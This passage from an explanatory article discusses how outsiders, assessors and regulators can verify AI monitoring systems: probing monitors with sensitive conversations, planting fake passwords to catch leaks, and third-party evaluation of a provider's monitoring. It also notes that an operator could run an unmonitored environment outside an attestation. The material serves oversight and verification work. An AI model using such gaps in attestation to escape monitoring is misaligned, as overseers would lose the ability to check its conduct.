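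Outsiders can test the monitor without seeing its weights. They could send it harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, such as union organising, and check whether it flags them. They could also plant fake passwords in prompts and see whether anyone tries to use them. According to Miller, the security researcher HD Moore did this with a range of AI providers, and a company that routes requests to these providers disconnected three of them as a result. Such a test can catch leaks outside the protected hardware that code reviewers might miss, but finding no leak does not prove that there is none.

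Such tests would be easier for people with access to the provider's systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. These assessors could also check whether the monitors disclose more than OpenAI promises.

A regulator might have the opposite worry, that the provider runs some traffic without a monitor. An attestation covers one isolated environment, and Gloria Z warns that the operator could start another on the same machine without the monitoring. The clinic can avoid this problem by checking the environment that handles its own requests. To show that nobody can use the model unmonitored, the provider would have to account for the work of all its chips, and there is no established way to do that yet.
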